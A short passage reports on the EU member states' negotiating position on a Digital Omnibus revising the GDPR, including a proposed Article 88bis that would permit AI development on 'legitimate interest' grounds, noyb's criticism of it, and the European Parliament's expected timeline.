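Lawmakers are also renegotiating the GDPR. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on October 21. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data, so the dispute over weights would remain. But a new Article 88bis would explicitly allow companies to develop and operate AI without consent on the basis of a "legitimate interest", though the right to object would still apply. *AI* (2026), by the privacy campaign group noyb, calls the plan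 a "digital expropriation" and argues that it contains no real safeguards.

This would mainly weaken claims that a developer had no legal basis for training on someone's pictures. None of it is law yet. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027, after which the two sides and the Commission must agree on a text.
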